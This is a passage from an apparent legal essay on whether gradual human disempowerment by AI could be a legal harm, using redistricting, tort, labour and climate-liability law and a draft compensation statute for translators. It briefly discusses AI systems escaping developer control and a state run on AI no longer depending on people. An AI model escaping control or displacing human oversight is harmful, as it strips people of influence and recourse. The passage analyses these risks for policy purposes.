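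Justice Kagan agreed with the result but suggested another theory. If the map had damaged the party's ability to organise, she wrote, the injury and the remedy would both be statewide, and no plaintiff would need to live in a rigged district. Her theory came close to treating influence itself as a legal interest. A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to bar federal courts from hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering. Roberts wrote that such claims rest on an instinct that a group's power should match its support, and that the Constitution contains no such rule. He cited Alabama in 1840, where the Whigs won 43 percent of the vote and none of the state's seats in Congress. He also saw no legal way to decide how much partisan gerrymandering is "too much".

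The University of Virginia School of Law's *Partisan Gerrymandering and Campaign Finance* traces the disagreement to whether a judge needs a standard of fairness to recognise an unfair map. Roberts thought so, and Kagan, dissenting, did not. An expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 maps of North Carolina that followed the state's non-partisan criteria, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat to Congress than the real map. Kagan could therefore measure how far the politicians had departed from their own rules. This resembles the climate studies that remove one company's emissions from a simulation. But nobody can generate 3,000 plausible versions of a country that has no AI, and no official rule specifies how much work or authority people would keep in them.

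In April 2026 racial minorities also lost much of the protection they had under *Gingles*. A federal judge had found that Louisiana probably needed a second Black-majority district among its six, so the state drew one. Other voters challenged it as racial discrimination and won. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Alito, writing for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the Voting Rights Act had not required the second district. A minority voter is entitled to "nothing less and nothing more" than the chance of success that results from the state's lawful criteria, which may include helping one party. A state is liable only if the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

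According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), Kagan objected in dissent that a state can now defend a dilutive map simply by announcing that it wanted a partisan advantage. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) quotes her as saying that states can dilute minority votes "without legal consequence". Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the decision reduced the statute to a ban on purposeful dilution, although Congress had written a test based on results. The Congressional Research Service reported that by mid-May some legislatures had eliminated majority-minority districts or were considering it.

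Alito's baseline would defeat a claim about AI, because by the same reasoning people would be entitled only to the influence left after companies had competed lawfully. *Callais* also requires challengers to produce a map drawn without considering race that meets all the state's lawful aims. Claimants against AI developers might similarly have to describe a way of selling AI that met all the developers' lawful aims, including profit, and still left people with more influence. Voting law restrains governments, not companies, so even the more generous rule in *Gingles* would not give anyone a claim against a developer.

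### At another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a concept of lost power that does not depend on measuring anyone's share. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if the interference never happens. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master allows it, so he must stay in the master's favour. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

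Suppose AI has replaced most work and two people each receive $60,000 a year from the state. Officials can stop the first person's payments without giving a reason. The second person can appeal to an independent tribunal, and voters can remove a government that cuts the payments. Both have the same income, but on Pettit's view only the first is dominated. The concept of domination therefore distinguishes a tolerable form of dependence from a dangerous one, which a calculation of damages cannot do.

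The law already regulates some positions of power without requiring a loss. In *Regal (Hastings) v. Gulliver* (1942), company directors bought shares in a subsidiary because the company could not afford them all, and later sold them at a profit. They had acted honestly and their company had lost nothing, but the House of Lords made them hand over the profit because they had earned it through their position. In 2016 the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should owe comparable duties to users whose personal data they hold. A judge might extend such duties to an AI system that manages someone's savings. But they would not help a translator who has been replaced by AI systems, because she never entrusted anything to the developers.

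American courts would struggle more with the idea that unused power is a harm. In *TransUnion*, Justice Kavanaugh refused damages to people whose false terrorist alerts had stayed in the company's files. Pettit would say they were at the company's mercy all along. The political theorists Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that if the mere possibility of interference destroys freedom, nobody is free, because almost any group of neighbours could join forces to overpower one person. They think freedom depends instead on how likely interference is. On their view, a very kind master does less harm than a cruel one, and a claimant would have to estimate the risk of interference.

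Pettit also insists that only an agent, such as a person, company or state, can dominate. This excludes markets, and so most of the competitive process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Some later writers dispute this limit. Alex Gourevitch, for example, argues that workers without property are dominated even if they can leave any particular employer, because they must work for somebody. One could say the same about a population that can choose between four AI developers but must depend on at least one. Gourevitch's account describes the loss better than Pettit's, but it gives a court no particular defendant to restrain.

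### Harm to society as a whole

In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, divided harm from AI into three categories. Individual harm affects one person's interests. Collective harm affects the interests of a group, such as people whom a face recognition system often misidentifies because of their skin colour. Societal harm affects an interest of society as a whole, such as the integrity of elections or the rule of law, and can exceed the sum of individual losses.

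In the translators example, one translator's lost fees are an individual harm and the profession's $1 billion loss is a collective one. Suppose officials also come to rely on AI translations of foreign laws and treaties, and nobody in the ministry can check them any longer. This is a societal harm because every citizen, including those who have saved money on translation, has an interest in a government that understands what it signs. The harm would remain even if the developers repaid the translators in full.

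Smuha gives three reasons why legal systems miss such harms. People often lack the information to see how an AI system affects society. The effect on each person may be too small to notice or to justify a lawsuit. And the law generally expects people to complain about their own interests, so nobody has a strong reason to defend interests that everyone shares. Her model is environmental law, which can require public monitoring, give everyone access to information, and let people challenge harmful projects without proving an individual loss.

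Her categories help explain why class actions fail here, since a class action combines individual harms and can at most address collective harm. But she starts from a definition much like Feinberg's, in which harm is the *wrongful* thwarting of an interest. Calling the loss of influence societal therefore identifies whose interest it is but doesn't establish that anyone has wronged them. Environmental law has an advantage because legislators have set pollution limits, and an official can tell when a factory has exceeded them.

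### The argument and its premises

None of these concepts yet gives a court a reason to hold someone liable. An argument that gradual disempowerment is a legal harm needs at least four premises:

1. People are entitled to some baseline of influence.
2. AI reduces their influence below it.
3. Someone is legally responsible for the reduction.
4. People's consent to each step does not excuse the whole.

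Democratic constitutions give some support to the first premise, as does the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which entitles citizens to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections. But these texts mostly protect formal participation, and everyone could keep the vote throughout the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Much of people's other influence came from being needed by employers and governments. A right to remain needed would resemble the monopoly that the Charles River Bridge Company tried to read into its charter. Choosing a historical baseline for people's influence would also be awkward, since in 1900 most women could not vote and many workers had no union.

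The premise is easier to defend if the baseline is a minimum rather than a share. A court could ask whether voters can still remove a government, or whether a person can get a human official to reconsider a decision that ruins her. European data protection law already gives people a limited right to human review of some automated decisions. A minimum avoids part of Roberts's question about how much is too much, because the judge doesn't have to distribute power fairly among everyone. But a great deal of relative disempowerment would not count as harm under this baseline.

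The second premise is a forecast, and Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disputes it in his August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. People have often resisted disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Strong labour protection might also spare the European Union some of what happens in the United States. Even the expectation of disempowerment could provoke enough opposition to prevent it.

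This critique is stronger against the claim that disempowerment will be smooth and worldwide than against the claim that it could happen. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a government may suppress a revolt. The Luddites lost, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Still, a forecast with so many possible outcomes would be very hard to prove in a civil case. A judge should also be careful with the critique because lawsuits are one way people resist, and it would be circular to reject a lawsuit on the ground that society will probably resist.

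The third premise has the least support in existing law. The tests from the climate cases might connect several developers and their clients to the result, but causation alone would not show that any of them acted wrongfully. A government is perhaps a better defendant, since it could have regulated the whole process. The Strasbourg court held Switzerland responsible for doing too little about a danger that others had mostly created. A claimant might argue by analogy that a state must protect the conditions for meaningful elections, though no court has held this. American law is less promising, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require a state to protect people from private harm.

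The fourth premise is the most defensible. Suppose, artificially, that influence can be valued in dollars. In a town of 10,000 people, anyone who switches to an AI service saves $100 a year, but each switch reduces everyone's influence by two cents. Each person gains $99.98 by switching, whatever the others do. If everyone switches, each person saves $100 but loses $200 in influence. Each agreed only to their own switch, not to the other 9,999. John Stuart Mill gave a further reason to limit what consent can excuse. He argued that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justified respecting his choice.

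However, many people's lawful choices can also combine to impose losses on others who did not consent. If enough shoppers prefer supermarkets, even villagers who never shopped elsewhere lose their high street. Courts do not treat the shoppers as wrongdoers, and lack of consent matters only if someone has violated a claimant's right. Voters may also have consented collectively by electing governments that promised to welcome AI. This argument weakens as voters lose influence, because an election expresses consent only if they could have stopped the process and still can.

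The fourth premise therefore depends on the first. People's small, separate purchases do not waive any right they have to a minimum of influence, but this matters only if they have such a right.

### Too early or too late

Even if a claimant could answer every other objection, suing early would mean that most of her loss was still a prediction. In *Rucho*, Roberts rejected a test that asked whether a party's advantage was likely to last, noting that predictions in the Court's two leading cases had been dramatically wrong. Indiana's Democrats, for example, lost their challenge to a Republican map in 1986 and controlled the state's lower house by 1991. If judges cannot forecast the next few elections in one state, they are unlikely to want to forecast how power will be distributed between people and machines.

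If she waits, a court may count only the most recent part of the loss. Suppose people's influence, by some agreed measure, falls by 3 percent a year. After twenty years they have lost 46 percent of it. A court that applied a three-year limitation period and compared the present only with the start of that period would find a loss of about 9 percent. People who grew up during the decline might not find even that unusual. *Callais* makes this harder in its own field, because judges must now give older discrimination much less weight than current evidence.

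A claimant who sues late may also find that no court can help. Judges rely on officials to enforce their orders, and officials usually comply partly because governments need public support. In the extreme case, governments would no longer need that support. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes, however brutal, depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. A state that ran on AI might not depend on people in this way. Well before then, a legislature under pressure from AI companies could abolish the claim, as New Zealand's did with climate torts.

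Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make AI developers pay before a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers have too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because no court can award damages after human extinction and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible. Weil would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the claimant's own loss, in smaller cases where similar conduct could have caused a disaster too large to compensate.

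Suppose an AI deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 million. The deployment also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a lesser accident that injures someone and costs her $1 million. If the developer pays an extra $100 million whenever the lesser accident happens, the expected extra payment is also $1 million, so the developer bears the cost of the larger risk in advance. In general, the extra payment is the expected uncompensable harm divided by the probability of the lesser accident.

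Existing doctrine is an obstacle to such awards. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a hundred times as large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone exposed to a risk to humanity.

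The proposal makes sense for an AI system that escapes its developer's control and causes limited damage but could have caused far more. Gradual disempowerment may never produce such a near miss. When a translator loses her clients, her loss is a small part of the larger harm, not a near miss. She also has no successful claim to which a judge could add punitive damages.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which relied on automated calculations rather than advanced AI, unlawfully demanded about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. Many had great difficulty getting an official to correct the mistake. If something similar happened because a ministry could no longer function without its AI system, the victims would have ordinary claims, and a judge could see those claims as a warning of something worse. But to apply Weil's formula, the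 judge would need the probability that such dependence would become permanent and a monetary value for the influence people would lose, and nobody can supply either.

Punitive damages might even have the wrong effect. Weil's method works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also make the large disaster less likely, and he would adjust awards according to how closely the two effects are connected. A developer facing large awards for a failure like Robodebt would try to make its system more accurate. Ministries would then have more reason to rely on it and less reason to keep officials who could do the work without it.

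## Statutes that made spread-out losses compensable

A legislature could change most of the rules that obstruct the translators' claims. Legislatures have several times provided money for losses that courts would not compensate, usually by removing only one or two of the things a claimant had to prove.

### Injuries without fault

In the nineteenth century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove that his employer had been careless. Even then, he could lose the case if he had been careless himself, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if a judge thought he had accepted the danger by taking the job. In 1910 New York passed a law that made employers in dangerous trades pay regardless of fault. The state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, because it thought making a blameless employer pay took the employer's property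 without due process. A day later, 146 people died in a fire at the Triangle clothing factory in Manhattan. New York amended its constitution in 1913 and passed a new law, which the Supreme Court upheld in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917).

Under workers' compensation laws, an injured worker typically gets medical care and about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit, and gives up the right to sue the employer. The worker must still show an injury that arose from the job.

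Congress also relaxed the proof of causation for coal miners. A 1969 statute created a presumption that mining had caused a miner's black lung disease if the miner had worked in mines for at least ten years. Since 1978 a tax on each ton of coal has paid for benefits when officials cannot identify a mining company to charge, which spreads the cost across the industry much as market-share liability does. But these miners still have a physical injury, and a law that removed only the need to prove fault and causation would do little for translators. Developers would still owe them nothing, because the law does not treat their loss as an injury.

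### Jobs lost to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for American workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade, did not require them to show that anyone had wronged them. Importing cheaper goods is not a legal wrong, and the government paid the benefits itself. The original 1962 version required proof that tariff cuts were the major cause of the job losses, and officials approved no group of workers until 1969. In 1974 Congress changed the test to whether imports had "contributed importantly", meaning that they were an important cause but not necessarily more important than any other.

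A small group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency could petition the Labor Department. Investigators collected the company's sales and employment figures and asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. In the standard case they had to find four things:

- A significant number of workers had lost their jobs or were about to.
- The company's sales or production had fallen.
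- Imports of competing goods had risen.
- The rise in imports had contributed importantly to both the job losses and the fall in sales or production.

Suppose a furniture factory laid off 120 of its 200 workers after three large customers switched to imported chairs. The department could certify all 120, including any the factory would have laid off anyway. Each could then apply for retraining and extended income support. Workers aged 50 or over who took a worse-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

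The programme reached few of the people hurt by trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that government payments rose by about $58 per resident for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in a local area. TAA accounted for only 23 cents of that, while disability benefits accounted for more than $8. TAA did seem to help those who got it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, and estimated that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. His method works only because similar groups got different decisions depending on the investigator, so certification was somewhat arbitrary.

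Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) comes closer than any of the court doctrines to compensating spread-out job losses, because it required no wrongdoer and no proof of why a particular worker had lost her job. Investigators asked factories' customers about imports, and an official could similarly ask translators' clients whether they had switched to AI. But the programme certified workers at a particular company, and most translators are freelancers. It also did not reliably cover work that produces nothing physical. The Labor Department refused programmers because it did not consider software an "article", and changed its policy in 2006 after some of them sued. Congress later included service workers for several years, but they lost their eligibility in 2021 when an older version of the law took effect again.

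On 1 July 2022, the department's authority to certify new groups lapsed because Congress had not renewed it. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan had proposed extending the programme to workers who lose their jobs to automation, but his bill did not pass.

### Charging companies by their share of emissions

Vermont and New York have tried to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage without proving what damage any one company's emissions caused. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to climate change cost recovery* covers companies responsible for at least a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2024. The Legislature's *Liability of responsible parties* makes them strictly liable and sets each company's share of the cost equal to its share of the emissions. The state treasurer first calculates what those emissions have cost Vermont and its residents. If the total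 were $2 billion, a company with 3 percent of the emissions would owe $60 million, which it could pay in nine annual instalments.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, fixes the total companies would owe at $75 billion over 25 years. A company with 4 percent of the covered emissions would owe $3 billion. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026), the money would pay for drainage, flood protection and similar projects. The payments would therefore benefit towns but would not compensate a family whose house had already flooded.

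The fossil fuel industry, a group of states and the federal government challenged New York's law, and two federal judges have ruled against it. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* describes the first decision, by Judge Brenda Sannes on 31 August 2026. A federal appeals court had already held in 2021 that New York City could not use state tort law to claim damages for worldwide emissions. New York State argued that its law was different because it was a statute and sought compensation for past emissions rather than cuts in future ones. Sannes saw "very little daylight" between the two cases. Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted* explains that she found no reason to let a state impose by statute a liability it could not impose through the courts.

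On 23 September a second judge, P. Kevin Castel, permanently barred state officials from enforcing the law, Gravel2Gavel reports. New York is appealing both decisions. A judge heard arguments in two suits against Vermont's law in March and had not ruled by early September. The Supreme Court's decision in the Boulder case may affect all of these cases. Lawmakers in 11 other states introduced similar bills, but New Jersey's has stalled and the rest have failed.

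These rulings might not stop a state from charging AI developers for lost work. Both judges relied on the Clean Air Act and on the federal government's control of foreign affairs, and both arguments would be much weaker against a charge on translation sold to clients inside the state. But Sannes also held that the Clean Air Act blocked New York's law even though the Environmental Protection Agency had in February withdrawn its basis for regulating greenhouse gases. A federal AI statute could similarly block state compensation for translators without providing any federal help in its place.

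Courts may also find charges for past conduct unconstitutional. *Federal Courts Block New York's Climate Superfund Act* (Jones, 2026) notes that Castel did not decide whether New York's law violated due process or took property unlawfully. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners who had last worked for it in the 1960s. A charge on future sales of AI translation would avoid most of this risk.

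### Dismissing a worker to use AI

In China, arbitrators and judges have ruled that replacing an employee with AI can be unlawful. Chinese law lets an employer end an employment contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer then owes severance pay, normally a month's wages for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employer owes double.

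In one case, a man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In early 2024 the company moved to automated collection and abolished his department, and at the end of the year it dismissed him, citing a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators ruled for Liu. According to Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025), they reasoned that a major change must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a new policy that forces a factory to move. They found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, and that by dismissing Liu it had passed an ordinary business risk on to him.

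A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case it published in April 2026. The worker, Zhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the answers of AI language models, until AI took over the checking. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that Zhou's employer offered him a lower position with a 40 percent pay cut and ended his contract when he refused. Zhou won at arbitration, in a district court and on appeal. The appeal judges found that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty, that it could have continued the contract, and that the pay cut made its alternative offer unreasonable. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan.

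Chinese courts do not treat earlier decisions as binding as American courts do, but the Hangzhou court published the case as one of several "typical examples", according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) describes the case as a model for later ones and identifies a third, similar ruling. CGTN (2026) reports that one of the Hangzhou rulings encouraged companies to retrain staff for more skilled posts before transferring them elsewhere.

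Liu and Zhou succeeded because each had a contract that restricted when his employer could end it. In Hohfeld's terms, they had rights and their employers had duties, whereas the translators have only a privilege to look for customers. The judges did not have to decide whether AI had harmed anyone, and the companies that made the AI owed nothing. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the permitted grounds for dismissal, although the employer must first try to find the worker another post, and American employers can dismiss most employees for almost any reason.

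Even the Chinese rule protects only people who already have a job. The analysts whom the bank in the first section never hired have no contract to enforce. A strict rule might make their position worse. If a company expects AI to do a job within three years and cannot then dismiss the person doing it, it has a reason to use freelancers or hire no one.

### Counting jobs that disappear

American law mostly requires employers to give notice of layoffs rather than to justify them. Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (WARN), most companies with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A company that fails to give notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The payment compensates for the missing notice, and a company that gives proper notice owes nothing under the Act.

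New York's stricter version requires 90 days' notice of layoffs. In March 2025 it became the first state to ask on the form whether automation had contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. None of the employers that had filed notices by early 2026, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes. But employers fill in the form themselves and gain nothing by answering yes, so their answers are weak evidence of whether AI caused any of the layoffs.

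A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill because of it. An official count would then include the forty analyst posts the bank left unfilled. The bill would not give anyone a right to compensation, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

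### Courts or legislatures

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known argument for leaving problems like this to legislatures. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, published in 1978 after his death, he argued that a court's authority depends on letting the people affected by its decision present evidence and arguments. They can't do this when a dispute is "polycentric", meaning that each part of the answer changes all the others. His example was a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne, and the same is true of the other paintings. He compared such problems to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others.

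Lost work fits this description well. Suppose a judge made developers pay translators $1 billion a year. Hospitals, exporters and immigrants would probably pay more for AI translation or go without it. Proofreaders and illustrators would ask why they had received nothing. None of these groups would be in court. Merrill's objection to public nuisance is partly the same, since he wants elected legislators to decide what the public's rights are.

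Fuller accepted that almost every case has some polycentric element, so the question is how much of it a court can handle. Supporters of litigation point out that courts can obtain facts that legislators lack. Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette companies in the 1990s brought out millions of pages of internal documents, which legislators and researchers still use. Lawsuits can also push legislators to act, as Ewing and Kysar hoped they would on climate change. For example, the economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000) that many employers came to support workers' compensation partly because injured workers had begun to win in court more often and for larger sums.

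Legislatures can also fail to act. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court wrote that the mass of asbestos claims "calls for national legislation". A bill to create a $140 billion compensation fund stalled in the Senate in 2006, and the claims stayed in the courts. Spreading a loss widely weakens its victims in politics as well as in court. The political scientist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Four developers facing a $1 billion charge can easily hire lobbyists. The 100,000 translators can at least form an association, but the people who would have entered the profession do not know who they are.

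On balance, Fuller's argument about who should design a payment scheme is persuasive, as is the reply's account of how legislators come to create one. But that account applies less well to translators than to injured workers. A judge who dismisses a claim because the loss is not a legal injury usually does so before the defendant has to hand over any documents, so the lawsuit reveals very little. Employers in 1910 also had a reason to pay for a scheme, because workers gave up claims that they were starting to win. Translators have no such claims to give up, so AI developers have much less reason to accept a similar bargain.

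### Bargaining over training data

People who supply something that AI developers need could ask for payment without proving harm. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool the rights to their work and negotiate together with AI companies. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They expect AI to worsen this problem by making it much cheaper to extract useful information from public text.

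An author who negotiates alone has little power, because a model would be just as good without her book, but an organisation that represents thousands of authors can refuse access to all their work. Vincent and colleagues want such organisations to negotiate over permitted uses and reporting as well as money. Their members would then keep some influence over AI, which damages could not give them. Collective bargaining addresses much the same problem as Wilf-Townsend's aggregate wrong, but through a contract, so no judge has to find that anyone acted unlawfully.

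The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which may treat independent sellers who agree on terms as a cartel. American employees are exempt when they form unions, but freelancers generally are not. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such bargaining lawful, and suggest that states might also be able to protect it. Seattle let Uber and Lyft drivers bargain collectively, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the city's ordinance was not immune from antitrust law, partly because the state had not clearly authorised it.

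Australia had more success with news publishers. A 2021 law let them bargain collectively with large platforms, which faced the threat of compulsory arbitration. Google and Meta signed deals worth many millions of dollars to avoid it. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals because it had concluded that its users had little interest in news.

Translators could face the same response. Developers have already trained models on existing translations and, as in the copyright example, could displace most of the same work using only free or licensed text. Translators would probably have more bargaining power in specialised fields where few public translations exist, such as medical records in rare languages, or in work that requires new human examples. Even a good agreement would pay them what their data is worth to developers, which may be much less than they have lost.

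### A statute for the translators

A legislature that wanted to compensate the translators directly would have to say who qualifies, what triggers payment, who pays and how much. TAA certified workers by company, but most translators are freelancers, so the statute would have to certify the whole occupation. It might cover anyone whose tax returns show at least $20,000 earned from translation in two of the past three years.

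As a trigger, the law might require the occupation's total earnings to fall by at least 20 percent and the Labor Department to find that AI contributed importantly to the fall. The translators' earnings have fallen by 30 percent, and AI caused two-thirds of the fall, so they would qualify. An occupation whose earnings had fallen by 19 percent would get nothing. Justice Cuéllar refused to draw such an arbitrary line around the gas leak at Porter Ranch, but legislators often draw them, for example when they set a pension age.

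If the four developers pay, the statute needs a way to measure each one's share. Legislators can simply choose whether to count revenue or pages, a question judges would have to argue over. Vermont's legislators made such a choice when they specified which federal figures officials use to convert fuel into emissions. Their law also lets officials correct for oil that one company extracted and another refined, so that they do not charge for it twice. An AI law would need a similar rule for cases where one company makes a model and another sells translation software based on it. Developers would recover some of the cost from clients through higher prices, which seems reasonable because clients have kept much of the saving. Alternatively, taxpayers could pay, as they did under TAA.

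The payment could follow TAA's wage insurance and cover half of the loss due to AI, which comes to a third of each translator's total loss of income. A translator whose earnings fell by $30,000 would get $10,000, and a poetry translator who had lost nothing would get nothing. Some of the money would go to people who had lost work because of the slump in publishing, not AI. That would be a serious objection to awarding damages in federal court, but Congress can pay a benefit to people nobody has injured.

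Suppose $300 million of the profession's $1.5 billion fall is work that new entrants would have taken over from retiring translators. Existing translators lost the other $1.2 billion and would receive $400 million a year. At the same rate, the entrants' share would be $100 million, which nobody can claim. The statute could still collect it from developers and spend it on training places open to any school leaver, without deciding which of them would have become translators. The total charge would be $500 million, of which the largest developer would pay $200 million.

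The law would also need an end date. If officials kept comparing earnings with the original $5 billion, developers might still be paying thirty years later for work that none of the remaining translators had ever done. TAA's wage insurance stopped after two years, which gave older workers some time to adjust but covered only a small part of what they might lose over the rest of their careers.
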